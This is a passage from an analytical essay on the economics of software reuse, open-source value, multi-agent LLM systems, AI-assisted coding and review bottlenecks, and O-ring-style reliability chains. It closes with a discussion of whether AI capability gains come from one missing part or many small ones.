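Mohagheghi and Conradi searched for quantitative studies of reuse in industry published between 1994 and 2005. They found eleven, none of which was an experiment, although they had expected overwhelming evidence for the benefits of reuse.

The evidence on productivity depends on what counts as output. Suppose a team works for ten weeks, writes 6,000 lines of code and adds 4,000 existing lines. Its apparent productivity, which counts all the code, is 1,000 lines a week, and its actual productivity, which counts only new code, is 600. Apparent productivity rose significantly with reuse in three of the four studies that measured it, but such a rise is almost automatic because existing code adds lines with little work. Only two studies measured actual productivity, and one of them found an increase. This measure is biased against reuse because it includes the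 hours spent fitting in old code but leaves out the code itself.

Effort per module, component or product is a more direct measure of whether reuse makes systems cheaper to build. It fell with reuse in all five studies that reported it, but only one, a large study by Selby, tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

The results on defects are stronger. In five of the six studies that measured defects per unit of code, reuse was associated with significantly fewer. One likely reason is that earlier users have already found many of the faults. Fewer defects also mean lower costs, because programmers spend much of their time on corrections. In a study by Thomas and colleagues, components reused unchanged needed 88% less correction work than new ones, and slightly modified components needed 35% less. Extensively modified components had about as many defects as new code. Defects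 in unchanged components were harder to fix, possibly because the programmers had not written the code and knew it less well.

Some of the benefit probably comes from which components people choose to reuse. In the two large studies that compared modules, those reused unchanged were significantly smaller than the others, so they might have been cheap and reliable even if nobody had reused them. The studies that compared whole projects avoid part of this problem, but they were small. Only one assigned developers to projects at random, and another depended on a single developer. Mohagheghi and Conradi also point out that companies are more likely to publish their successes.

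Reuse also showed benefits in controlled experiments outside the review. Frakes and Terry describe one in which programmers worked with and without ROPE, a system that helped them find and understand existing components. In the 43 programs written with ROPE, an average of 79% of the code and design came from existing components. With ROPE, the programmers took significantly less time on all the experimental programs and made fewer errors, though the difference in errors was less clear. In another experiment, Chen and Lee found that reusable components raised output, measured in lines of code per hour, by 30% to 90%. That measure has the same weakness as apparent productivity if it includes the reused lines.

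Later reviews cover more companies, but the data is still weak. Barros-Justo, Pinciroli and colleagues (2018), in *What software reuse benefits have been transferred to the industry?*, selected 49 industrial papers from 2,413 search results. The most common benefits were higher quality, reported in 28 papers, and higher productivity, reported in 25. But only 13 papers discussed threats to the validity of their methods, and the team concluded that a lack of empirical data made the benefits hard to evaluate.

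The most useful cost figures come from *An Empirical Analysis of the Costs of Clone- and Platform-Oriented Software Reuse* (Krüger and Berger, 2020), which combined 57 publications with 26 interviews at Axis, a Swedish maker of network cameras. It compared two ways of reusing software: copying an old system and changing the copy, and building a shared platform from which developers can derive many versions. In the median report, a feature for a shared platform cost about 20% more to develop than one for a single product, while a new version of the product cost about 67% less. The median overall saving was 52%.

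These medians come from only five reports for the cost of features, nine for the cost of new versions and five for the overall saving. Some reports compare the platform with copying, and others compare it with building each system separately. The baseline matters because copying is itself a cheap form of reuse, with a saving of 35% in one report. A company that already copies its old systems would therefore gain less from a platform than one that starts from scratch each time.

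Bauer and Vetrò (2016) compared two large companies and found that the benefits of reuse did not appear where tools and infrastructure were fragmented. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed people who build systems with autonomous functions, which makes it more relevant to AI than most of this literature. Of 30 respondents, 63% reported that reuse had raised productivity, but only 37% reported lower costs. The rest were split fairly evenly between unchanged and higher costs. The sample is small and the answers are opinions, but they suggest that reuse can raise productivity without lowering costs.

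Together, the studies make it likely that an organisation with many similar products can build each one more cheaply from shared parts. A saving of around half seems plausible for companies that organise their work around reuse, but it is not a safe estimate for a typical company.

### What open-source software is worth

Most of these studies concern parts that one company made for itself. Open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free, spreads the cost over far more users. *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates how much it would cost to replace open-source software.

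Free software leaves no sales records, so *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) uses two datasets to identify which packages companies use. The first, Census II, covers open-source code inside the products that companies sell. The second comes from BuiltWith, a service that scans websites for the technology behind them. According to the paper, these scans cover nearly nine million sites.

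Hoffmann and colleagues then calculated two values. The supply-side value is the cost of rewriting every widely used package once, according to The Decoder's *Study open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*. The demand-side value is the cost if each firm had to rebuild the packages it uses. According to the abstract, quoted by the programmer Willison (2024), the supply-side value is $4.15 billion and the demand-side value is $8.8 trillion. Without open-source software, according to the same abstract, firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software than they do now.

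The second value is about 2,100 times the first. On average, each dollar spent programming these packages saves firms about $2,100 in total, far more than any company's internal library saves per dollar.

The software developer Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, considers the paper fundamentally flawed, though helpful in parts. The $8.8 trillion is more than two and a half times the $3.4 trillion that firms spend on software, and they wouldn't really spend that much to replace open-source packages. If the packages disappeared, many firms would buy a commercial product, share the cost of a replacement or do without. Few would write their own web server. The estimate also depends heavily on the programming language Go. Code in Go accounts for more than $5 trillion of the demand-side value, over four times as much as second-placed JavaScript, according to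 heise online's *Harvard study*. An error in measuring the use of Go would therefore change the total a great deal.

The supply-side value depends less on what firms would do instead, but it is also an estimate. It relies on COCOMO II, a standard model that predicts programming effort from a program's size and other factors. The model may therefore underestimate the work behind a package that contains very little code but took years of arguments and failed designs to get right.

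heise online reports that about 5% of the developers account for 93% of the supply-side value and 96% of the demand-side value. Downloads of AI models on Hugging Face are similarly concentrated. This fits the cost argument, since a part has to be written only once, however many people use it. It also makes the number of new packages a poor guide to how much money reuse saves.

### Does the cost fall faster and faster?

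Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou measured the value of a stock of software at a single point in time. Their estimate is good evidence that sharing software saves a lot of money, but it cannot show whether the cost of building new systems is falling at an increasing rate.

If the same parts only gain more users, the formula implies the opposite. In the IBM example, going from one system to ten cuts the cost per system from 142 to 61, but going from ten to 100 cuts it only to 53. Widely used open-source packages already provide most of the savings that come from adding users. If 2,100 firms share a package that cost 1.5 times as much to write as an ordinary version because it had to be reusable, each firm's share is about 0.07% of the cost of writing an ordinary version alone, so doubling the number of users would save each firm almost nothing more.

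Costs could keep falling if shared parts made up more of each system. The table below again sets b to 0.2 and assumes that enough systems share the parts to make the cost of creating them negligible.

| Share of each system made of shared parts | Cost per system | Systems for the price of one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 84 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 68 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 52 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 36 | 2.8 |
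| 100% | 20 | 5.0 |

Each step cuts the cost by the same 16 points, but the number of systems a fixed budget can buy rises by more each time. Someone who counts finished systems could therefore mistake a steady increase in reuse for compounding. The gain would still stop at five systems for the price of one, unless fitting the parts together also got cheaper.

The most direct claim that savings accelerate comes from the US Navy's AEGIS weapon system, which runs on about 100 ships and contains more than ten million lines of code. *The More You Do, the More You Save* (Gregg, Scharadin and Clements, 2015) reports that each product added to the AEGIS family saved more than the one before. The developers describe each version by a list of features, and a program then selects the matching requirements and code. If a new ship needs only a new combination of existing features, the main extra cost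 is writing its list. Sharing both requirements and code also saved more than the combined savings from sharing each alone, because the same lists work for both.

The total saving from 2011 to 2013 was $119 million. This is the difference between what the programme spent and an estimate of what separate development would have cost, so its accuracy depends on that estimate. Two of the three authors worked for Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, and the third worked for the company that sells the configuration software. The evidence also comes from a single case, in which one contractor controlled the whole design.

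Even if their figures are right, the acceleration has a limit. Suppose each product would cost $10 million to develop separately, and the shared parts save $4 million on the first, $6 million on the second and $8 million on the third. The saving per product is growing, but it can never exceed $10 million. Once it reaches that limit, total savings can grow only linearly, by $10 million with each new product.

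To show that costs fall at an accelerating rate more generally, researchers would need to track the cost of comparable systems for years as the stock of parts grew. Only two of the eleven studies in Mohagheghi and Conradi's review reported data over several releases or years. Measuring this for AI systems would be harder, because models improve and change price at the same time, and AI can now write some of the components. Any of these changes could lower the cost of an AI assistant, so a fall in cost alone would not show that reuse was responsible.

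## What does it cost to make the parts work together?

In the formula for the cost of reuse, b is the cost of fitting one shared part into a system, and it doesn't depend on how many other parts the system has. But a part may also have to work with those other parts, and the number of possible pairs among n parts, n(n − 1)/2, grows faster than n.

Suppose making two parts work together costs 2% as much as writing one part. A system of 21 parts has 210 pairs, or ten per part, so b is 0.2, the same as IBM's estimate. A system of 101 parts has 5,050 pairs, or 50 per part, so b is 1 and reuse saves nothing.

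Most real systems avoid this because most of their parts never interact. A program that extracts fields from a PDF form works the same way whichever search tool the user has installed. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Parts | All possible pairs | Pairs if each part interacts with four others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 20 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2,000 |

In the right-hand column, the work per part stays constant as the system grows, and so does b.

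Good interfaces help keep a system close to the right-hand column. Connecting ten AI assistants directly to 50 business tools would take 500 connectors. With a shared protocol such as MCP, programmers need to adapt each assistant and each tool only once, for 60 adaptations in total. But a protocol settles only the form of the messages. If a tool returns a meeting date as 4/5, meaning 5 April, and the assistant reads it as 4 May, the assistant will have the wrong day even though both followed the protocol.

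### How dependence between parts slows improvement

Dependence also makes a system harder to improve after someone has built it. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the costs of d − 1 others, so every change affects a cluster of d parts. At each attempt, the model picks a part at random, draws new random costs for its whole cluster, and keeps them only if the cluster's total cost falls. After many attempts, the cost of the technology is proportional to

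t^(−1/(γd))

where t is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part.

The exponent is easy to check when γ is 1, which means that a new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. For a part on its own, the chance of beating the current cost c is proportional to c. In a cluster, all d new costs have to be low at the same time, so the chance is proportional to cᵈ. A successful attempt lowers the cost by an amount proportional to c. The average change per attempt is therefore

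dc/dt = −K × c^(d+1)

where K is a constant. Dividing by c^(d+1) and integrating gives c^(−d) = dKt + constant. When t is large, c is proportional to t^(−1/d), as the formula predicts.

Doubling the number of attempts halves the cost when parts are independent (d = 1), but cuts it by only 13% when parts come in clusters of five. The next table shows the factor by which a builder must increase attempts to get larger reductions, once the long-run pattern holds.

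| Reduction in cost | Independent parts | Clusters of three | Clusters of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| To a quarter | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
| To a tenth | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The exponent, which sets the long-run rate of improvement, depends on how many parts each change disturbs, not on the total number of parts. A system with more parts takes longer to settle into the pattern.

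In real designs, some changes disturb more parts than others, and the parts that are hardest to improve eventually account for most of the cost. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design with seven parts. The hardest part to improve required changes to at least four parts at once, while the next hardest required changes to only two. Total cost stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply on the rare occasions when the hardest part improved.

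In the model, people try changes at random and never redesign the connections. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better, and they propose, but do not run, a test against real designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. The figures in the table are therefore not forecasts, but they show why it matters whether a builder can replace a language model on its own, as in the DeepSWE harness, or must also rewrite the instructions, tool descriptions and tests.

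### Hidden dependencies

Builders of machine-learning systems met this problem well before AI agents existed. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that these systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain, and that much of the expense comes from the connections between their parts. They described this expense as technical debt, meaning the later cost of shortcuts that let a team finish sooner.

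Part of the cost is "glue code", which moves data into and out of a general-purpose package. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. They wrote that a team may then spend less by writing its own solution than by reusing the package. They also recommended wrapping packages in common interfaces.

Other dependencies are harder to find. Suppose a bank's fraud model uses another team's risk score, which has always been ten points too high, and the model has learned to correct for the error. When the other team fixes its score, the fraud model starts to underestimate risk, even though the score is now more accurate and nothing else has changed. If the fraud team never told anyone that it uses the score, the other team has no reason to warn it. Sculley and colleagues call such a user an "undeclared consumer".

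They call the general problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model weighs all its inputs together, so a change in one input can change how much the others should count. Combining several models does not remove the problem. A group of models often works well because its members make different mistakes. Replacing one member with a more accurate model can make the group worse if the new model's mistakes are ones the others also make.

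Sculley and colleagues reported experience, not measurements. Today's language models probably need less glue code because they can read a tool's output as ordinary text, but the entanglement is likely to remain. Everything in a model's context can affect its output, so a new skill's description may change how an agent handles unrelated requests.

Ordinary software has hidden dependencies too. In March 2016, the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew his packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, after a dispute over the name of one of them. One of the others was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the left of a piece of text. Widely used tools such as Babel depended on it through other packages, so installations failed around the world until npm restored it later that day. The disruption came from a dependency that many developers did not know they had, on code that any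 of them could have written in minutes.

Old experimental code left in a system can also be expensive. Teams can rarely test every combination of the leftover branches. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because such code behaved unexpectedly.

### When the parts are AI agents

A multi-agent system divides a task among several language-model agents, which have their own instructions and context and usually exchange messages. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of such systems at work. They report success rates for six systems, which failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. The tests differed between systems, and the models used, GPT-4o and Claude 3, are now old.

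*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* sorts failures into 14 kinds. In an early version covering about 200 tasks, 42% of the failures came from the system's design and specifications, such as when an agent repeated a finished step or did not recognise when to stop. Another 37% arose between agents, for instance because one withheld information that another needed. The remaining 21% were failures to check the result properly. The later version extends the collection to more than 1,600 records and keeps the 14 kinds.

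Some of these failures are basic interface errors. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system that must first list, in a fixed format, the agents it will recruit. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting mistakes caused 22% to 57% of the system's errors, depending on the test. A stronger model would probably make fewer of them. Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models will be enough in general, because even organisations of capable people fail when they are badly structured. Changes to roles and structure did help, but the improvement Cemri and colleagues highlight, for a simulated software company called ChatDev, was only 15.6%.

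A list of failures cannot show whether one agent would have done better, since a single agent can also repeat a step or stop too early. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with multi-agent systems. They tested 260 configurations, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave every design the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In the independent design, several agents work separately and the system joins their answers. In the decentralised design, the agents debate until they agree. In the centralised design, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results. The hybrid design has a coordinator but also lets the agents message each other directly. The table shows the average share of tasks solved on five of the six sets.

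| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

Financial analysis suits a team because the agents can work in parallel. One can study regulation and news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Centralised teams solved 80.8% more of these tasks than a single agent. In Minecraft crafting, by contrast, each step depends on the one before, as an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and then crafts the object. The centralised teams gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up their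 budget on messages. Even the best team design, the hybrid, solved 39% fewer tasks than one agent.

Averaged over all six sets of tasks, centralised teams solved almost exactly as many tasks as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%), but took 27.7 turns instead of 7.2. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns T for n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For large teams, doubling the number of agents multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3, slightly less than the factor of about 4 expected if every pair of agents exchanged messages. The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, though both figures are extrapolated from averages for smaller teams.

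According to Kim and colleagues, extra agents usually stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. This rule fitted 94% of the model and task combinations on software repair and command-line tasks, but it is only a rough guide. Decentralised teams gained slightly on office work, where one agent already solved 63%, while centralised teams lost 19% on the command-line tasks, where one agent solved only 34%. The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker when the analysis accounts for how similar results are within each set of tasks.

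In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, but this figure measures the extra computation caused by coordination failures. Measured by the tasks that teams failed, the increase was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

The fixed budget matters a great deal because each trial allowed about 4,800 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning on average, so every added agent left less for the others. A company that gives each agent an ample budget may get better results, but it must pay for the extra computing. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a team at much lower cost. Adding agents therefore makes most sense when the task divides into separate pieces, a single agent does poorly, and someone can check the combined answer.

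### More code, few more releases

If AI makes the parts take less effort to write, assembling and checking them should take up a larger share of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this effect among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from one year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents. In the table, a commit is a recorded set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project's main code, and a release is a version packaged for use.

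| Type of output | Amount relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast because only the commits figure includes the effect of autonomous agents. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate the agents' effect on releases, since the agents cannot release software themselves. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by 140%.

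Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and is zero for things useless without each other, such as left and right shoes. Suppose that 1% more code, with no extra human effort, yields 0.5% more output at the next stage. By their formula, doubling the code would then yield 21% more output, and even an unlimited amount would yield only 26% more.

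The bottleneck is plausible, but the estimate is not independent evidence for it, because the researchers derived the elasticity from the same shrinking gains it is meant to explain. Counting releases may also understate progress, because a team that maintains one product can use AI to put twice as many features into each version without publishing more versions.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase. Comparisons with colleagues in the same month put the effect of each developer's own AI use at about 1.5-fold. The full effect of AI lies between the two figures,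 because some of the remaining rise may have come from AI tools that reached everyone at once.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the number of new features rose, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

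The company got past the review bottleneck partly by reviewing less. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is weak evidence of how hard the code will be to maintain.

Other studies of review have less clear results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, though AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to approval and merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans in open-source AI projects reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared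 after weighting by contributor. Automated review does not seem to remove the burden. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), interviews suggested that developers adopted AI review because they already had too many pull requests, but the survey did not support the idea that AI review solves this problem.

Some evidence also suggests that the difficulty of assembling parts limits the gains from AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Older code tends to have more hidden dependencies, which make changes harder to fit in. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

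Demand matters mostly after release. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they studied and little change in the fourth, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. Weak demand could also reduce releases, since a developer who expects no users has little reason to finish an app.

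Review is the best-supported explanation for the gap between code and releases, because the company's records show that reviewers' workload rose as output grew. Fitting the parts together probably contributes too, especially in old systems, but neither study recorded how many hours developers spent on it. Without that data, forecasters cannot tell how much of the gap better interfaces would close and how much depends on faster review.

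## When does adding one part produce a disproportionate gain?

When review limits what a company can release, a model that writes code faster adds little, while a modest improvement in review could add a lot. Code and review are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. The best-known model of strong complementarity is from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named it after the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because those seals malfunctioned in the cold.

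In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks. The quality of a task, q, is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after someone has done it. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Mistakes in different tasks are independent. Leaving aside capital and the number of workers, expected output is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

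The same formula gives the chance that an AI agent completes a chain of steps when any mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step chain about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time, so raising per-step accuracy by four percentage points more than doubles the success rate.

The next table shows how often the chain succeeds if one of the 20 steps is weaker than the rest.

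| Success rate of the weak step | Other 19 steps at 80% | Other 19 steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 41% |
| 99% | 1.4% | 82% |

While the weak step stays at 10%, improving the other steps adds little. Even if the other 19 went from 99% to perfect, the chain's success rate would rise only from 8% to 10%. Fixing the weak step multiplies the success rate by about ten in both columns, but that adds 74 percentage points when the other steps are good and only about one when they are mediocre. The success rate can therefore stagnate for a long time and then jump if the weak step is fixed suddenly. If the weak step instead improves by a few points a year, the chain's success rate rises in proportion.

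Complementarity also affects who gets the best parts. In Kremer's model, firms whose workers are already good at the other tasks gain the most from a good worker in the remaining task. They therefore pay the most, and the best workers end up together. These firms also take on processes with more tasks. By the same logic, a better language model is worth most to builders whose tools are already reliable.

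### How reliability limits the length of a task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. They ask how long a task can be before a model's chance of a flawless run falls to s. If each step succeeds with probability p, the answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table uses an even chance of success, so s is 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Length of task in steps |
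|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

An increase of only 0.9 percentage points in a model's accuracy on single steps, from 99% to 99.9%, lets it complete tasks ten times as long.

This calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues measured how models actually perform by giving them a list of common words, each with a number, and asking them to keep a running total as words arrived. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

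Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes were in their context. Inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns led the models to make more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

Reasoning also extended the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could complete no more than six, while R1, a version of it trained to reason, completed over 100. The best model at the time, GPT-5, reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, a difference an ordinary test would hardly detect.

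Those models are now old, and adding up numbers is a narrow task in which every step is about equally hard. On other long tasks, most errors occur at a few hard steps, according to *LEAD* (2026). Such a task is more like the chain with one weak step, so adding a special tool for the hard steps may help more than using a slightly better model for every step.

### Checks between the steps

Builders of AI systems can sometimes make up for a mediocre component by running the same step several times and comparing the answers, whereas Kremer assumes that a firm cannot replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used this repetition to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller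 one. The system correctly made all 1,048,575 moves needed for 20 disks.

The system uses a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each vote on a move. It accepts an answer once that answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance of accepting the right one is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

In the 20-step chain with 95% accuracy, requiring a lead of two votes raises accuracy per step to about 99.7%. The whole chain then succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 36%, and each step uses an average of 2.2 calls. The effect is more abrupt in a million-step task. The table assumes that a single answer is right 99% of the time.

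| Required lead in votes | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | practically zero |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 99% |

A slightly stricter check turns a system that usually fails into one that almost always succeeds. In the actual run, a lead of three votes was enough, because the model's error rate was closer to one in a thousand.

The result depends on conditions that many tasks do not meet. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so they showed that a model can follow a very long plan but did not show that it can make one. The right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one, or extra votes make the result worse. Voting also helps little if the model keeps making the same mistake. The system reduced repeated mistakes by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these often came from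 reasoning that had gone wrong, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

How often the system checks its work also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on complete answers extended the task length only marginally. Meyerson's formula may explain why. With a 1% error rate, voting every 1,000 steps instead of every step raises the expected cost more than ten-thousandfold, because an agent very rarely gets 1,000 steps right in a row. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) applies the same lesson to MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. A model worked through MD5 in a 196-step transcript of interdependent tool calls, and repeated sampling made each basic arithmetic operation reliable.

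### Why automation can come in bundles

Checks also affect how much work a company gives to AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or let AI do it and check the output. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last output, and if it is wrong, the AI repeats the whole run. When one check takes t minutes, the person spends on average

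t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

minutes on the run, where the q's are the AI's chances of success at each step.

In one example, a hard step comes before an easy one. If we read the time units as minutes, a person needs six minutes to do the hard step and eight to do the easy one, or four to check the easy step's output. An AI of quality α succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α¹¹.

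| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Minutes of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | A person does both steps | 14.0 |
| 0.70 | AI does the easy step | 11.7 |
| 0.92 | AI does the easy step | 10.3 |
| 0.95 | AI does both steps | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | AI does both steps | 4.0 |

Improving the AI saves no time while its quality is below 0.5. Raising its quality from 0.70 to 0.92 saves 1.4 minutes, and raising it from 0.92 to 1.00 saves another 6.3. At 0.92 the AI takes over a second step, and its success at that step depends heavily on its quality. The time needed therefore starts to fall nearly 30 times as fast, though it does not jump at that point.

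The order of the steps matters too. In another example, two of a job's four steps suit AI fairly well. If they are adjacent, one check covers both and using AI is worthwhile. If a hard step separates them, the cheapest choice is for a person to do all four. In data on business processes and occupations, Demirer and colleagues found that workers used AI for a smaller share of the job when the steps that suit AI were scattered. The data on occupations is weaker evidence because a language model supplied the order of the tasks. If the pattern holds, a new component is worth most when it fills a gap between steps that AI already does well.

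Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *O-Ring Automation*. Task qualities multiply, as in Kremer's model, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. That changes whether automating the next task is worthwhile, so a firm may adopt several machines at once even though machine quality has improved smoothly. The tasks left to people also become more valuable, and wages can rise as long as automation is partial.

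Both models describe a single firm or worker. Across an economy, firms would reach their thresholds at different times, so total gains could rise smoothly even if each firm's came in bursts.

### One missing part or many small ones?

Some forecasters apply this reasoning to AI as a whole. If nearly all the parts of a very capable AI already exist, adding the last one could bring out the value of all the others at once. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the difficulty of making a system more intelligent its "recalcitrance". According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on the subject, he thinks AI might have very little recalcitrance if only one crucial idea were missing and most of the other pieces were already in place.

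The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book. They allow that modern AIs may "quietly cross some threshold". Their examples of remaining weaknesses in July 2025 were long-term memory and consistent planning. Many tasks need both, so fixing either could matter far beyond the video games they used as an example.

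The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question at length with Yudkowsky from 2008, disagrees. He argues that capability rests on many parts, each of which contributes little. A team that finds one more useful part gets slightly ahead, but everyone else is also looking for improvements, so no single project should suddenly outpace the rest of the world. An economist writing for Econlib summarized Hanson's prediction that superintelligence, if it came, would come "in a gradual and decentralized manner".

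Suppose the 20-step chain succeeds 1.2% of the time. On the missing-part view, 19 steps work 99% of the time and the last works only 1.4% of the time, so raising that one step to 99% lifts the chain's success rate to 82%. On Hanson's view, all 20 steps work 80% of the time, and developers raise them to 99% one by one.

| Steps improved | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
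| 10 | 9.7% |
| 15 | 28% |
| 19 | 66% |
| 20 | 82% |

Here each repair multiplies the success rate by about 1.24, whereas the single repair on the missing-part view multiplies it by about 70. But the first of the 20 repairs adds only 0.3 percentage points, and the last adds 16. Success rates can therefore stay low for a long time and then rise sharply even if no single part was missing. To distinguish the two views, a forecaster should look at the ratio between success rates before and after each change, not the shape of the curve.

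The two views also differ on timing. If one part is missing, there should be a few large jumps with long gaps between them, and past trends would be little help in predicting the next one. If Hanson is right, improvements should be small and frequent and come from many developers, so past trends should be a fairly good guide.

There is some evidence for each view. The step from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 looks like supplying a missing part, since training one model to reason let it do at least 15 times as many additions in a turn. But *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, explains that training neural networks with several layers took many tricks, such as choosing the starting weights carefully. That history is closer to Hanson's picture, because something that looks like one insight from outside may have needed dozens of smaller ones before it worked.

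The reading group summary *Superintelligence 6* finds Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak, since much of it relies on stocks of unused hardware and written knowledge that are one-off and probably used up already. Adding a missing part also gives a one-off gain. Once the chain succeeds 82% of the time, no further repair can raise its success rate by more than about a fifth. Its developers could go on to longer tasks, but those may have weak steps of their own.

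### Why a harness can do what its model cannot

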